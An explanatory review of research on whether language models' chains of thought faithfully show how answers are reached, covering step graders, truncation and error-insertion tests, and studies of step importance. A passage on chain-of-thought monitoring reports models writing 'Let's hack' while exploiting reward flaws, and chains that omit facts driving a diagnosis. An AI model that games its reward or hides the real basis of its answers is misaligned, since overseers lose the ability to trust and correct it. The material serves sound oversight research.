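In the whole-chain task, the judges often noticed that something was wrong without finding the right step. When they flagged an altered chain, they named a step within two places of the planted error 76% to 81% of the time. They tended to name a step too early, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps on average. Mittal and Arike suspect that judges stop at the first suspicious step. The judges also flagged 40% to 55% of the intact chains, so some of these early answers were probably false alarms that happened to come before the planted error.

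A judge has more chances to raise a false alarm in a long chain. If it had an independent 10.4% chance of flagging each of 13 sound steps, it would flag at least one in about 76% of chains. The 40.4% for o4-mini is low by that standard.

The test's design probably also raised the false-alarm rate. The prompts for both tasks leave out the question that the chain is meant to solve. The single-step prompt also requires that the earlier steps contain everything needed to derive the next one, so a judge that applies it strictly should reject a sound step that brings in a number from the question. In ProcessBench, where judges see the problem, o1-mini accepted 91.7% to 97.9% of the sound solutions, depending on the set. The two tests also differ in other ways, including solution length and the wording of the instructions, but the range of 40% to 55% still likely overstates how often judges would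 raise false alarms in ordinary use.

With single steps, o4-mini caught 93.1% of changed numbers and 94.9% of changed operators, but only 81.1% of the 37 moderate rewrites, which altered more of the wording and still read naturally. The steps it missed contained fewer mathematical symbols. A sentence such as "we just need to cancel the common factor" gives a judge less to check than an equation, which it can compare with the previous line. When o4-mini accepted an altered step, its explanation tended to include the claim that the step "directly follows".

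All three judges caught 79.8% of the altered steps, and they often missed different ones. Mittal and Arike suggest that a combination of judges could detect more than 98%. But a combination that flags a step whenever any one judge does would also flag at least 29.6% of sound steps, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone flags that many.

### Missing steps

*C2-Faith* also tests whether judges notice missing steps. Mittal and Arike randomly deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps in each of the same 450 chains. A 13-step chain has eight middle steps, so deleting 70% removes six. The judges, who this time also saw the question, rated "coverage" from 0 to 4, where 3 means most but not all of the relevant steps are present and 4 means nothing is missing.

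| Middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

Even when 70% of the middle of a chain was removed, the judges gave an average score of about 3. They were also poor at ranking chains by how much important content they had lost. At 70% removal, the rank correlation between a judge's scores and the reference (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

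However, the reference scores come from GPT-4.1, one of the judges under test, and no person checked them. To produce them, GPT-4.1 was given the original chain and a list of the deleted steps. The reference doesn't seem to favour GPT-4.1 much, because o4-mini's average score was closer to it than GPT-4.1's average as a judge at every level of deletion. But people might have been more lenient than the reference, since some of the deleted steps may have been routine algebra that a competent reader can fill in. The judges' own scores are firmer evidence, because they fell by less than one point on a five-level scale as the deletions rose from 10% to 70%.

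*C2-Faith* treats "causality" and coverage as two parts of faithfulness. It uses "causality" to mean that each step follows logically from the ones before it, which is a property of the text and is separate from causal dependence. Model B's chain in the pen example deserves full marks for both, although its answer came from a leaked key.

### Credit for plausible mistakes

The judges in *C2-Faith* raised many false alarms, but trained step graders most often fail by accepting wrong steps, which Agrawal and colleagues call over-crediting. They compared graders on PRMBench, another test of step-level grading. The bottom row shows their retrained version of the first grader.

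| Grader | Wrong steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 31% | 5% | 26 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 51% | 17% | 34 |
| GenPRM-7B | 74% | 48% | 26 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 58% | 17% | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, retrained | 53% | 13% | 40 |

The Qwen grader, one of the strongest on ProcessBench, missed 69% of the wrong steps. GenPRM-7B made the opposite error, flagging almost half of the sound steps, and was no better at telling wrong steps from sound ones.

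Agrawal and colleagues trace over-crediting partly to the training labels. A single wrong step makes a solution wrong, but most of its other steps may be fine. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the step labels are positive, although few of the solutions are correct. The usual penalty treats each step separately, so a grader that gives high scores to anything fluent will be right about most steps.

They argue that accepting bad work does more harm than rejecting good work, and support this with a simple model of best-of-N selection. Suppose a grader only passes or fails whole solutions, and the system picks at random among those that pass. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, α the share of incorrect ones that pass, and β the share of correct ones that fail. With enough solutions at least one will pass, and the chance that the chosen one is correct approaches

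p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

If p is 0.3, α is 0.5 and β is 0, the limit is about 46%, and generating more solutions can't raise it. Cutting α to 0.1 raises the limit to about 81%. If α is 0, the limit is 100% for any β below 1, though a higher β means the system needs more solutions to find a correct one that passes.

In this model, rejecting good work is harmless only if the grader never passes bad work. With α and β both at 0.5, the limit falls from 46% to 30%, the same as choosing at random. Real graders make both kinds of mistake. They also give scores on a scale, so the result of selection depends mostly on which work scores highest.

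To reduce over-crediting, Agrawal and colleagues developed PRISM, a training method that teaches a grader to compare steps. Each training example contains a good and a bad next step for the same partial solution. If the grader gives these steps scores of r⁺ and r⁻, the penalty is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty depends only on the difference between the scores and shrinks as the good step's score rises relative to the bad one's. Training begins with pairs that the grader can already tell apart easily and moves on to closer ones.

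PRM800K yielded about 26,000 such pairs. The researchers raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as bad continuations. In the pen problem, "the pens cost £12" is true but would count as a bad first step because it comes too early. PRISM trains a grader to judge the order and completeness of steps as well as their correctness.

After retraining, the Qwen grader accepted 47.1% of wrong steps on PRMBench, down from 69.3%. It also rejected more sound steps, but the gap between its acceptance rates for sound and wrong steps grew from 26 to 40 points, so it had become better at telling them apart, not just stricter. On ProcessBench, its average F1 score was about 73 before retraining and 72 after, although the abstract claims an improvement on both benchmarks. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, for instance, the grader located 58.5% of errors, up from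 54.6%, but accepted only 72.6% of sound solutions, down from 85.5%.

### Length, and the missing question

A grader can also respond to features that have little to do with correctness, such as length. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened reasoning steps by duplicating text or by having a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite them in a wordier style with the same meaning. The same step grader consistently gave the longer versions higher scores than the originals. Duplicated text adds no reasoning, so it shouldn't raise a score, though a wordy rewrite might deserve some extra credit if it spells out a justification that the original left implicit.

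Their correction subtracts the part of the score that they attribute to length. If r is the original score of a step and ℓ its length in tokens, the corrected score is w(r − c) − αℓ, where c and α are constants and w, between 0 and 1, is the output of a second network that learns to track wordiness. When the grader selected among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the correction raised average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks from 57.9% to 61.5% and reduced the average length of the chosen solutions from 440 tokens to 258. For two other solving models, accuracy rose by only about one point. Subtracting only a fixed amount per token shortened the chosen solutions less and barely changed accuracy.

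Graders may not even check that a solution answers the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by removing the question from the input, replacing it with a different one, or changing the numbers in it. Scores changed least when they removed the question and most, especially on GSM8K, when they changed its numbers.

They also checked whether graders could still choose good solutions. The table gives the percentage of right answers for three graders, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork grader chose among 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Llama graders chose among eight solutions by a much weaker model.

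| What the grader saw | Skywork step grader | Llama answer grader | Llama step grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grader, one attempt | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution only | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Solution and a wrong question | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

When the question was removed, the Skywork grader kept almost all of its benefit and the Llama graders kept more than two-thirds. Xu and colleagues conclude that graders mainly reward solutions for being consistent and complete, and do little to check whether the solutions follow from the question.

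The other rows suggest a milder reading. The benefit disappeared when the graders had the wrong question, so they do use the question when they have it. Removing the question may take away little information, because a written solution tends to repeat the important facts from the problem. A careful person could check much of the arithmetic without it.

Judging by this result, these graders are likely to miss a misreading of the question when the rest of the solution is consistent. For example, the solution to the pen problem that misreads the offer as two pens for £3 and arrives at £27 has no internal inconsistency, so a grader can find the mistake only by comparing the solution with the question. If graders often caught such misreadings, removing the question should have hurt their choices more, unless misreadings were rare in these solutions. The experiment covers four graders from 2024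 with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and larger judges that reason before they answer may behave differently.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. In the cosine problem, a judge could overlook the false identity but still name step 2 because it wrongly rejected the equation 180 − 208 = −28. ProcessBench would count the response as correct because it checks only the step number. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in judge models and in reward models that write out their reasoning. They introduced a measure called rationale consistency, which compares a judge's reasons with those people give.

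Recent frontier models with similar verdict accuracy differed in rationale consistency, so a newer judge may match another in accuracy and still have worse reasons for its verdicts. Rewarding a grader only for correct verdicts during training lowered its rationale consistency. Rewarding good reasons as well reversed the decline and improved the verdicts. The resulting grader scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82% on JudgeBench, two tests in which a grader picks the better of two responses, and beat training on verdicts alone by an average of 5%.

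Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term is strong, since a judge's reasons can differ from people's without any intent to deceive. Their measure also relies on the reasons the judge writes, which may not be what produced its verdict.

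## Why can correct steps fail to show how the answer was reached?

Better training may remove most of the grading errors described so far. But Models A and B from the pen example wrote the same chain, so even a grader that never misjudged a step would give them the same score, although only Model A used the chain to reach its answer.

Let g(q, c) be the grader's score for a chain c written in answer to a question q. Let D(M, q, c) be 1 if model M's answer depends on the steps in c, and 0 otherwise. D is 1 for Model A and 0 for Model B, but q and c are the same for both, so g gives them the same score and can't match D for both. Making g more accurate doesn't help, because g doesn't take the model as an input. *SIFT* (2026) defines its detector of unfaithful reasoning to take the model as an input, along with the question and the chain.

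An intervention can separate the two models. If a researcher changes "6 packs" to "7 packs" and lets each model continue, Model A calculates 7 × 2 and answers £14, while Model B still answers £12. (This assumes that Model A doesn't notice the change and correct it, a complication for all methods that edit steps.)

A text grader can still make a statistical guess, but its accuracy depends on knowing what kinds of models produce the text. If 90% of chains like this one come from models that use their steps, a score of 0.9 for dependence is right on average. If developers then release many models like Model B, the same score becomes badly wrong, although the chains look no different.

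### An exact checker for mazes

The same is true of a flawless formal checker, because its verdict also depends only on the question and the text. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied models whose reasoning a program could check exactly. They trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training data included, before each path, a record of a search by A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. A* gives each cell the score f = g + h, where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. Of the cells waiting to be explored, it always takes the one with the lowest f. A line such as "create 4 7 c3 c5" records a cell at position (4, 7) with g = 3 and h = 5, so a program can test every line against the maze and the rules of the algorithm.

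The trained models often produced a correct path after an invalid search record. The researchers also trained models on records swapped between mazes, so each record described a search of a different maze. These models found correct paths about as often as the models trained on the right records, and more often on unfamiliar kinds of maze. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper that reports similar experiments, found only a loose correlation between valid records and correct paths. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records.

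The checker's verdicts on the records were accurate, but they poorly predicted whether the path was right. The models also can't have gotten their paths from the swapped records in the way a reader would suppose, so it isn't safe to assume that a valid record supplied the path that follows it. The experiment doesn't show that large models treat their chains this way. These small models had never learned from ordinary language, and training on irrelevant records encourages a model to ignore their content.

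### Evidence in the text itself

Some chains do contain evidence about how the model reached its answer. Suppose a third model writes "18/3 = 7 packs, then 6 × 2 = 12" and answers £12. The 12 can't have come from the 7, so the model did something that the chain leaves out.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025) searched for such silent corrections in the work of five models on standard mathematics and science questions. In one example, GPT-4o had to find how many bananas were on a tree, given that Raj had eaten 70 and had twice as many left in his basket. It called the number in the basket y and wrote y = 2 × y, which holds only if y is 0. Two steps later it used y = 2 × 70 = 140 without comment and reached the correct total of 310. A judge model found silent corrections in at most 0.12% of each model's correct answers on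 GSM8K and about 2% on MATH.

A silent correction is hard to interpret. The model may have memorised the answer and not used the chain to reach it. It may have made a slip in notation while working with the right quantity throughout, or it may have noticed the error and recalculated without mentioning it. In the last two cases, the answer could still depend on the later steps, including the 140. Arcuschin and colleagues reported the search as a negative result because the questions were old enough for the models to have seen them in training, and memorisation was a plausible explanation for every case they found. A model that had memorised the answer would be in Model B's position, but we can't tell from the chain whether it had.

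The researchers had more success finding illogical shortcuts on problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upward. Its final answer, n = 1, is correct, but its written reasoning contains no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it classed the step as invalid.

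This chain misdescribes the work behind its conclusion, but the answer may still depend on it, since the model could have generalised from the two trials it wrote down. Whether a written proof is sound therefore doesn't establish whether the answer depended on it. When the researchers had the model redo problems on which it had taken shortcuts, it took one again in 17 of 26 new attempts, and only five of those 17 reached the right answer. This suggests that the model was guessing on many of these problems and didn't already have the answer.

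Comparing several chains from one model gives stronger evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned from the hemispheres and correctly answered No. When they swapped the two places, it wrote that "south of" means little for places so far apart, and usually answered No again, this time incorrectly. A grader would have no reason to mark down the first chain, and only the second indicates that the model may have been leaning towards No on both questions.

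The researchers wrote 4,834 such pairs of questions and tested 15 leading models of the time. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors fitted a general lean towards Yes or No on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. In about 18% of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the model cited the same facts in both versions but argued from them differently. Those cases can't be explained by the wording leading the model to recall different facts.

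This test changes the question by swapping the places, which a grader of single chains cannot do. The researchers call what they measured "behavioural" faithfulness. It is necessary but not sufficient for a match with the model's internal process, because a model could be consistent across both questions and still reach its answers in a way that its stated steps don't describe.

They conclude that chains of thought are more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. The formal argument above leads to the same conclusion. A contradiction in the text rules out the simplest account, in which the model followed its steps exactly as written, but a chain without one fits both Model A and Model B.

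Du and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they trained models to pick out the steps that shift a solver's probable answer by more than ten percentage points. In solutions with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps these models ranked in the top 0.5% did cause such a shift, close to the maximum that measurement noise allowed. In correct solutions, only 8% to 16% did, although the noise allowed up to 72%. Part of the gap may arise because the step that causes the shift in a wrong solution is often the one that announces the answer, which is easy to spot.

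Their measure also differs from causal dependence. If the model would work out the same value in any continuation, writing that value down doesn't shift the probable answer, but replacing it with a false one still might.

### When correctness is enough

For someone who wants a proof, a correct one is just as good if the model copied it or wrote it after settling on the result. Best-of-N selection doesn't require the answer to depend on the written steps either. Yu and colleagues found tasks on which cutting a model's chain of thought short barely changed its answer, but they still value checkable chains because these help people decide whether to trust an answer, find errors and learn from the solution.

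Whether the answer depended on the chain matters when someone uses the chain to predict what the model will do next. Suppose a shop uses one of the two models to price its orders, and the next customer wants 24 pens. Model A will charge £16 if it works the same way again, but Model B took its earlier answer from a key that doesn't cover the new order.

Researchers disagree about how faithful a chain of thought must be to be useful for oversight. Arcuschin and colleagues advise caution in safety-critical settings, but they also cite an argument by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist that people overstate the safety implications of unfaithful chains. On this view, other methods of explaining models have similar trouble with faithfulness and produce less expressive explanations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chain can add a useful layer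 of safety without representing the model's whole reasoning process. For example, models that exploit flaws in their reward have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their chains.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify what the chains are used for. A monitor that flags "Let's hack" can be valuable even if many chains are incomplete, because an investigator can follow up each flag. Treating a harmless-looking chain as proof that a model is safe requires far more, and Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that such monitoring can create a false sense of safety.

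### When a model has to write its working down

The most substantial reply to the argument is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing. Korbak and colleagues base this reply on the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading language models. To produce a token, a Transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. The result of a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back as input. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through the written text.

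Korbak and colleagues derive the "externalized reasoning property" from this. For sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can by default understand what it writes. The need for working memory follows from the architecture. The claim that people can understand the chain is empirical. Models learn from human text before they learn to reason at length, so they tend to use words as people do. Models may also write out reasoning they could have done internally, but Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable.

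Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify how much a model can compute without writing anything down. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest run of basic operations, each depending on the one before, between one readable point and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they calculated an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length the bound is 11,662, and doubling the text adds only 20. In a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from token to token, the bound grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Models that feed internal states back to themselves in place of words could have much greater depth still.

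These bounds limit what the architecture could compute. A trained model may manage far less, so the bounds don't identify which tasks require written reasoning. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that a related measure closely follows the number of layers in open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. At least by that measure, models with the standard design have not rapidly gained capacity for long unwritten reasoning.

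The reply is compatible with the formal argument because it relies on knowledge about models that isn't in the text. If no available model could answer a question without using its chain, Model B is impossible for that question, and D is 1 whichever model wrote the chain. But whether the chain is needed depends on the combination of model, question and prompt. Copying a leaked answer takes almost no serial computation, so a model with a leaked key doesn't need its chain even for an olympiad problem. Pricing 18 pens is probably too easy for the reply to apply.

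Even if a model needs its chain of thought to solve a hard task, that shows only that it used some of the information in the chain. Korbak and colleagues accept that other relevant reasoning may stay hidden, that models might come to use words in ways people can't decode, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. *State over Tokens* (2025) compares a chain to the saved state of a computation, which has to contain what the next stage needs but not a full account of the earlier stages. The model may also use the words in the chain in ways that differ from their ordinary meaning.

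*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that current models can typically be monitored through their chain of thought on tasks that require one. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found exceptions in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave Qwen3-8B patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They counted the chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. Then they removed one fact about the patient and measured how much the model's accuracy fell.

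If p₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the fact and p₀ is the rate without it, at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the correct responses depend at least partly on the fact. For example, if the rates were 50% and 40%, the share would be at least 20%. In the experiment, on average, at least 19% of correct responses depended on the patient's sex and at least 24% on a field headed "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone). The reasoning chains almost never gave either fact as a reason for the diagnosis.

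These facts might have affected the answer directly, even if the model needed the chain for other parts of the task. To test this, the researchers took chains written without the fact, cut them off where the model had settled on an answer, and added the fact to the prompt while keeping the chain fixed. The patient's sex then had only about 7% of its usual effect, and the thyroxine field about 14%. Most of the influence therefore came through the writing of the chain, even though the chain did not disclose it. The researchers tested only harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters. They suspect that chains become monitorable when a model must devote many consecutive tokens to the factor in question.

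Their experiment describes a collection of responses, so it can't show how the model reached any single one. In the invented example, 50 of every 100 responses are correct with the fact and 40 without it. At least ten of the 50 depend at least partly on the fact, but the experiment doesn't identify which ones.

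## How do researchers test dependence by editing the written steps?

In the pen example, changing "6 packs" to "7 packs" shows the difference between the two models because only Model A's answer changes to match. Researchers make similar edits to real chains of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried four: cutting the chain short, inserting a mistake, rewording the text and replacing it with filler. Many later tests are variants of these.

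The figures are dated because they describe one generation of models. Most come from a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model trained on human feedback to be a helpful assistant. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects from school science to algebra and logic. It wrote 100 chains of reasoning for each question, and after each chain a further prompt asked for its single most likely answer. The chains averaged only four sentences.

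### Cutting the chain short

In truncation, the researchers cut the chain off after each sentence in turn and make the model answer from what remains. They then count how often this answer matches the one the model gave after its full chain. If the two nearly always match even when the model is given none of the chain, the text is probably post-hoc reasoning. If they seldom match until late in the chain, the answer depended on most of the chain.

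Lanham and colleagues reduced this curve to one number, the area over the curve (AOC). If m(x) is the match rate when the model sees a fraction x of its chain, then AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ m(x) dx. Suppose a model writes four-sentence chains, and its match rate is 40% with no sentences, 45% after one, 60% after two, 90% after three and 100% after all four. With straight lines between these points, the area under the curve is 0.25 × (0.425 + 0.525 + 0.75 + 0.95), or about 0.66, so the AOC is about 0.34. The table compares this with three other invented curves.

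| Match rate after | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 sentences | AOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | 40% | 45% | 60% | 90% | 100% | 0.34 |
| Answer settled before the chain | 92% | 94% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 0.04 |
| All the work in the first sentence | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |
| All the work in the last sentence | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 0.70 |

In the last two rows, the model depends completely on its chain, since without the key sentence it only guesses among five options. Yet one AOC is seven times the other, because the score reflects both how much a model relies on its chain and how late in the chain it reaches the answer. A model that relies completely on its chain can therefore have a low AOC if it reaches the answer early.

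These are some of the actual results, with those for inserted mistakes alongside:

| Question set | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy gain from the chain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

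The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets with the lowest scores. How much the model depended on the chain had little to do with how much the chain helped, since a model can follow its written steps to a wrong answer. LogiQA had the second-highest AOC, after AQuA, but the chain hardly improved accuracy there, and on HellaSwag it made the model less accurate.

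Truncation can also miss steps that a model uses but doesn't need. If Model A can price 18 pens without written steps, it will answer £12 wherever the researchers cut its chain, and so will Model B. Both get an AOC of 0, although Model A did use its steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes truncation, which tests whether a model needs its chain, from inserting an error, which tests whether the chain constrains what the model writes next. Researchers use newer truncation scores, such as CIR and TRACE, to study how training changes a model's reasoning.

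### Inserting a mistake

Lanham and colleagues had another language model rewrite one sentence of a chain to contain an error. The original model then continued from the altered sentence and gave an answer. If the answer changes, the model is probably not ignoring its chain. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the chain or corrected the error. The researchers judged that at least 80% of the rewrites contained a plausible mistake, so up to a fifth may have had no real error to follow.

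Multiple-choice answers can hide some of a model's dependence on its written steps. In one AQuA question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the share with at least four is 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%. When an edit to the written steps changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues noticed that in such cases the model often picked the option nearest to its result. Here the nearest option was the correct answer, 7.2%. If the model had picked it, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the mistake had carried through the whole calculation.

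On every question set, the AOC for mistakes was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the AOC for truncation. One likely reason is that a mistake can lead a model away from an answer it would have reached unaided, whereas truncation only removes help. Chance may also explain part of the gap, because a newly sampled continuation sometimes ends in a different answer even when the chain is unaltered. Running the same number of continuations from unaltered chains would show how much.

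Later versions of the test use errors suited to the task. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) inserts wrong nesting depths in bracket-matching problems, swapped names in logic puzzles and wrong sums in GSM8K. It measures drops in the model's confidence as well as changes of answer, so it can detect the effect of an edit that cuts confidence from 95% to 60% without changing the answer. The study includes only chains that ended in correct answers. This helps distinguish weak dependence from failure at the task, but it excludes chains that misled the model.

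*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) applied the corruption test to 14 models on four medical benchmarks. The median change in accuracy was about zero. Prompting for a chain of thought also did no better than asking for the answer directly, so we would expect damage to the chain to do little harm. However, unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence than unchanged answers. If an edit changed five answers in a hundred from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same even though ten answers had depended on the text.

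### Rewording and filler

Lanham and colleagues used the other two edits to test other explanations of why chains help. One explanation is that the model encodes useful information in its choice of words or punctuation, where a human reader wouldn't notice it. To check, they had a language model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, then had the original model continue from there. They didn't reword whole chains because the last sentences usually state the answer, which the model would have repeated. Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all the question sets. If a hidden code had produced the gains, rewording should have reduced them, unless the code could survive rewording, such as one based on the order of the facts.

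The model might also benefit only from the extra computation it performs while producing more tokens, regardless of what words they form. To test this, the researchers replaced each chain with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for that question. Accuracy did not rise, and it fell slightly on some question sets, so extra tokens alone did not help this model. The model could still have done unstated work while writing real sentences, because a string of dots gives it much less information to use.

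Researchers now also test dependence by replacing the written steps with filler. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single "..." because earlier work had found repeated filler less reliable. The score is 1 if the answer changes and 0 otherwise. This amounts to truncating the chain before its first sentence, so it also misses chains that the model uses but doesn't need.

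### Do larger models depend less on their chains?

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models wrote less faithful reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain of reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, the share of changed answers was lower for larger models and easier sums.

To save computation, the researchers compared only answers given with and without a chain. This comparison is the first point on the truncation curve, and it measures how much a model needs its chain. A large model that can do a sum without writing out the steps will give the same answer both times, even if it follows its written steps carefully when it has them. The finding is therefore good evidence that larger models needed their chains less on these fairly easy questions, but poor evidence that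 they ignored them. The pattern also did not hold among the smallest models, which gained little from writing chains and on most question sets changed their answers less often than the 13-billion-parameter model.

### Scoring a single step

The tests so far mostly assess whole chains. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues test each step by comparing the model's answers when the step is intact and when it is damaged. They make the model answer immediately after the step and measure the probability that it gives its original final answer, y\*. To damage a step, they add or subtract 1, 2 or 3 from the numbers in it, or delete the step if it has no numbers.

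They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too. Let C be the original context, C′ the altered one, s the original step and s′ the damaged one. Leaving out the question, which stays the same throughout, the True-Thinking Score is

TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y\* | C, s) − P(y\* | C, s′)| + |P(y\* | C′, s) − P(y\* | C′, s′)| ).

The part with C estimates whether the step is necessary when everything before it is sound, and the part with C′ estimates whether the step can lead the model to its answer without reliable support. The researchers take absolute values to measure the size of the effect, regardless of whether the step helps or misleads.

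The step "6 × 2 = 12" in the pen problem can illustrate the score, using invented probabilities. If the line before it correctly gives 6 packs, the model can work out the price anyway, so damaging the step lowers the probability of £12 only from 0.99 to 0.97. If that line wrongly gives 8 packs, damaging the step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.15. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.02 and 0.75, or about 0.39. A test that left the earlier line intact would have measured only the 0.02 drop.

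The revised paper covers eleven open-weight models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the average step scored about 0.03 on AIME competition problems, with 6.4% of steps scoring above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. The researchers call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". On the MATH problems, these made up nearly 60% of the steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. The older finding on size might lead one to expect the opposite, though the tasks and the measure differ.

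Some of these steps look like careful checking. Nemotron3-Nano, for example, simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then wrote out a check. Damaging the numbers in that check changed the model's confidence in cot x by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were also damaged.

The percentages probably overstate how much of a chain doesn't affect the answer. A model that has to answer early in a long solution will rarely be right, whether the latest step is sound or not. The probability of a correct answer is close to zero in both cases, so the difference is too, even if the step contributes a lot later. Later steps had higher scores on average, which is consistent with this explanation.

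Zhao and colleagues also removed steps from finished chains and had the model answer from what remained. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This supports the ranking, but a step that gave the model a good idea may be safe to remove once later steps contain that idea. Their training experiment is more persuasive because the model had to write new solutions. After training on shortened chains, Nemotron3-Nano-30B kept its 88% accuracy on MATH while its average chain fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but the token counts give 33%.

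### Letting the model write the alternative

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) have the model restart 100 times from just before a sentence, writing a new sentence and finishing the solution each time. They also have it continue 100 times from just after the original sentence, then compare the two sets of final answers. This method avoids forced answers and artificial text.

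Many of the new sentences repeat the original in other words and so reveal little about its effect. The researchers therefore keep only continuations whose new sentence, T, differs in meaning from the original, S, according to a program that measures the similarity of sentences. With A′ for the answers after T and A for the answers after S,

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A) ].

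D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time without the sentence and 80% with it, and always gives the same wrong answer when it is wrong. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

One of their examples shows why forced answers can mislead. The model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20, overlooking the leading zero. In its thirteenth sentence, it switched to converting the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually gave the correct answer, 19. In the resampled solutions, accuracy rose sharply at that sentence. Forcing an answer there misses the change because the model has chosen a better method but hasn't yet carried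 it out.

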